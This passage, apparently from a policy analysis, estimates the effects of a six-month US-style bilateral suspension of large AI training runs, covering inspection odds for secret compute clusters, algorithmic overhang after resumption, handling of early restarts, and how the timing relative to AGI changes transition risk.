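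The suspension would do little to find hidden projects. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in six months, eight times the limit for a single run. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance of finding such a project in a year, they would have only about an 11 percent chance of finding it in those six months. The agreement therefore depends on cheating bringing little advantage. Secret military centres would raise the same doubt about whether the other side was cheating. Each side could let the other measure the electricity entering a military site from outside the fence, though armed forces may refuse even that. Few researchers would move abroad or go underground, since they could keep their jobs and return to full-speed work within months.

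By the end of the six-month suspension, better chips and algorithms would make a given budget go about 2.1 times further. That equals a little over three months of ordinary progress, so even if developers used the whole gain at once, a net delay of nearly three months would remain. The gain could be larger if AI systems were used to improve algorithms during the suspension. To limit the jump when training resumes, the agreement could keep inspectors in place for another two months and, during that time, forbid any run larger than the largest one before the suspension. Algorithmic progress alone would still make a run of that size about 1.7 times as effective as before.

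Either country might switch its centres on a few days early. The agreement should treat this as a minor breach, because a week's head start would do less harm than a crisis. The agreement should also end automatically unless both governments choose to extend it. If only one wanted more time, it would have to decide whether to keep its own centres off, but it could not accuse the other of breaking a promise.

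The value of the six-month suspension depends mostly on when it starts. The transition risk in this example is 20 percent, with background risk and the overhang left out. If research reduces that risk at the steady rate of 0.10 a year used earlier, the suspension lowers it only to 19 percent, and a one-off enforcement risk of 1.2 percent would cancel the gain. If the suspension starts just after AGI becomes available, and researchers then learn as fast as Bostrom expects, the risk falls to about 13 percent, and it would take an enforcement risk of almost 8 percent to cancel the gain. But a country that already had AGI might be able to reach superintelligence with a secret training run, and inspectors would probably not find it in time.
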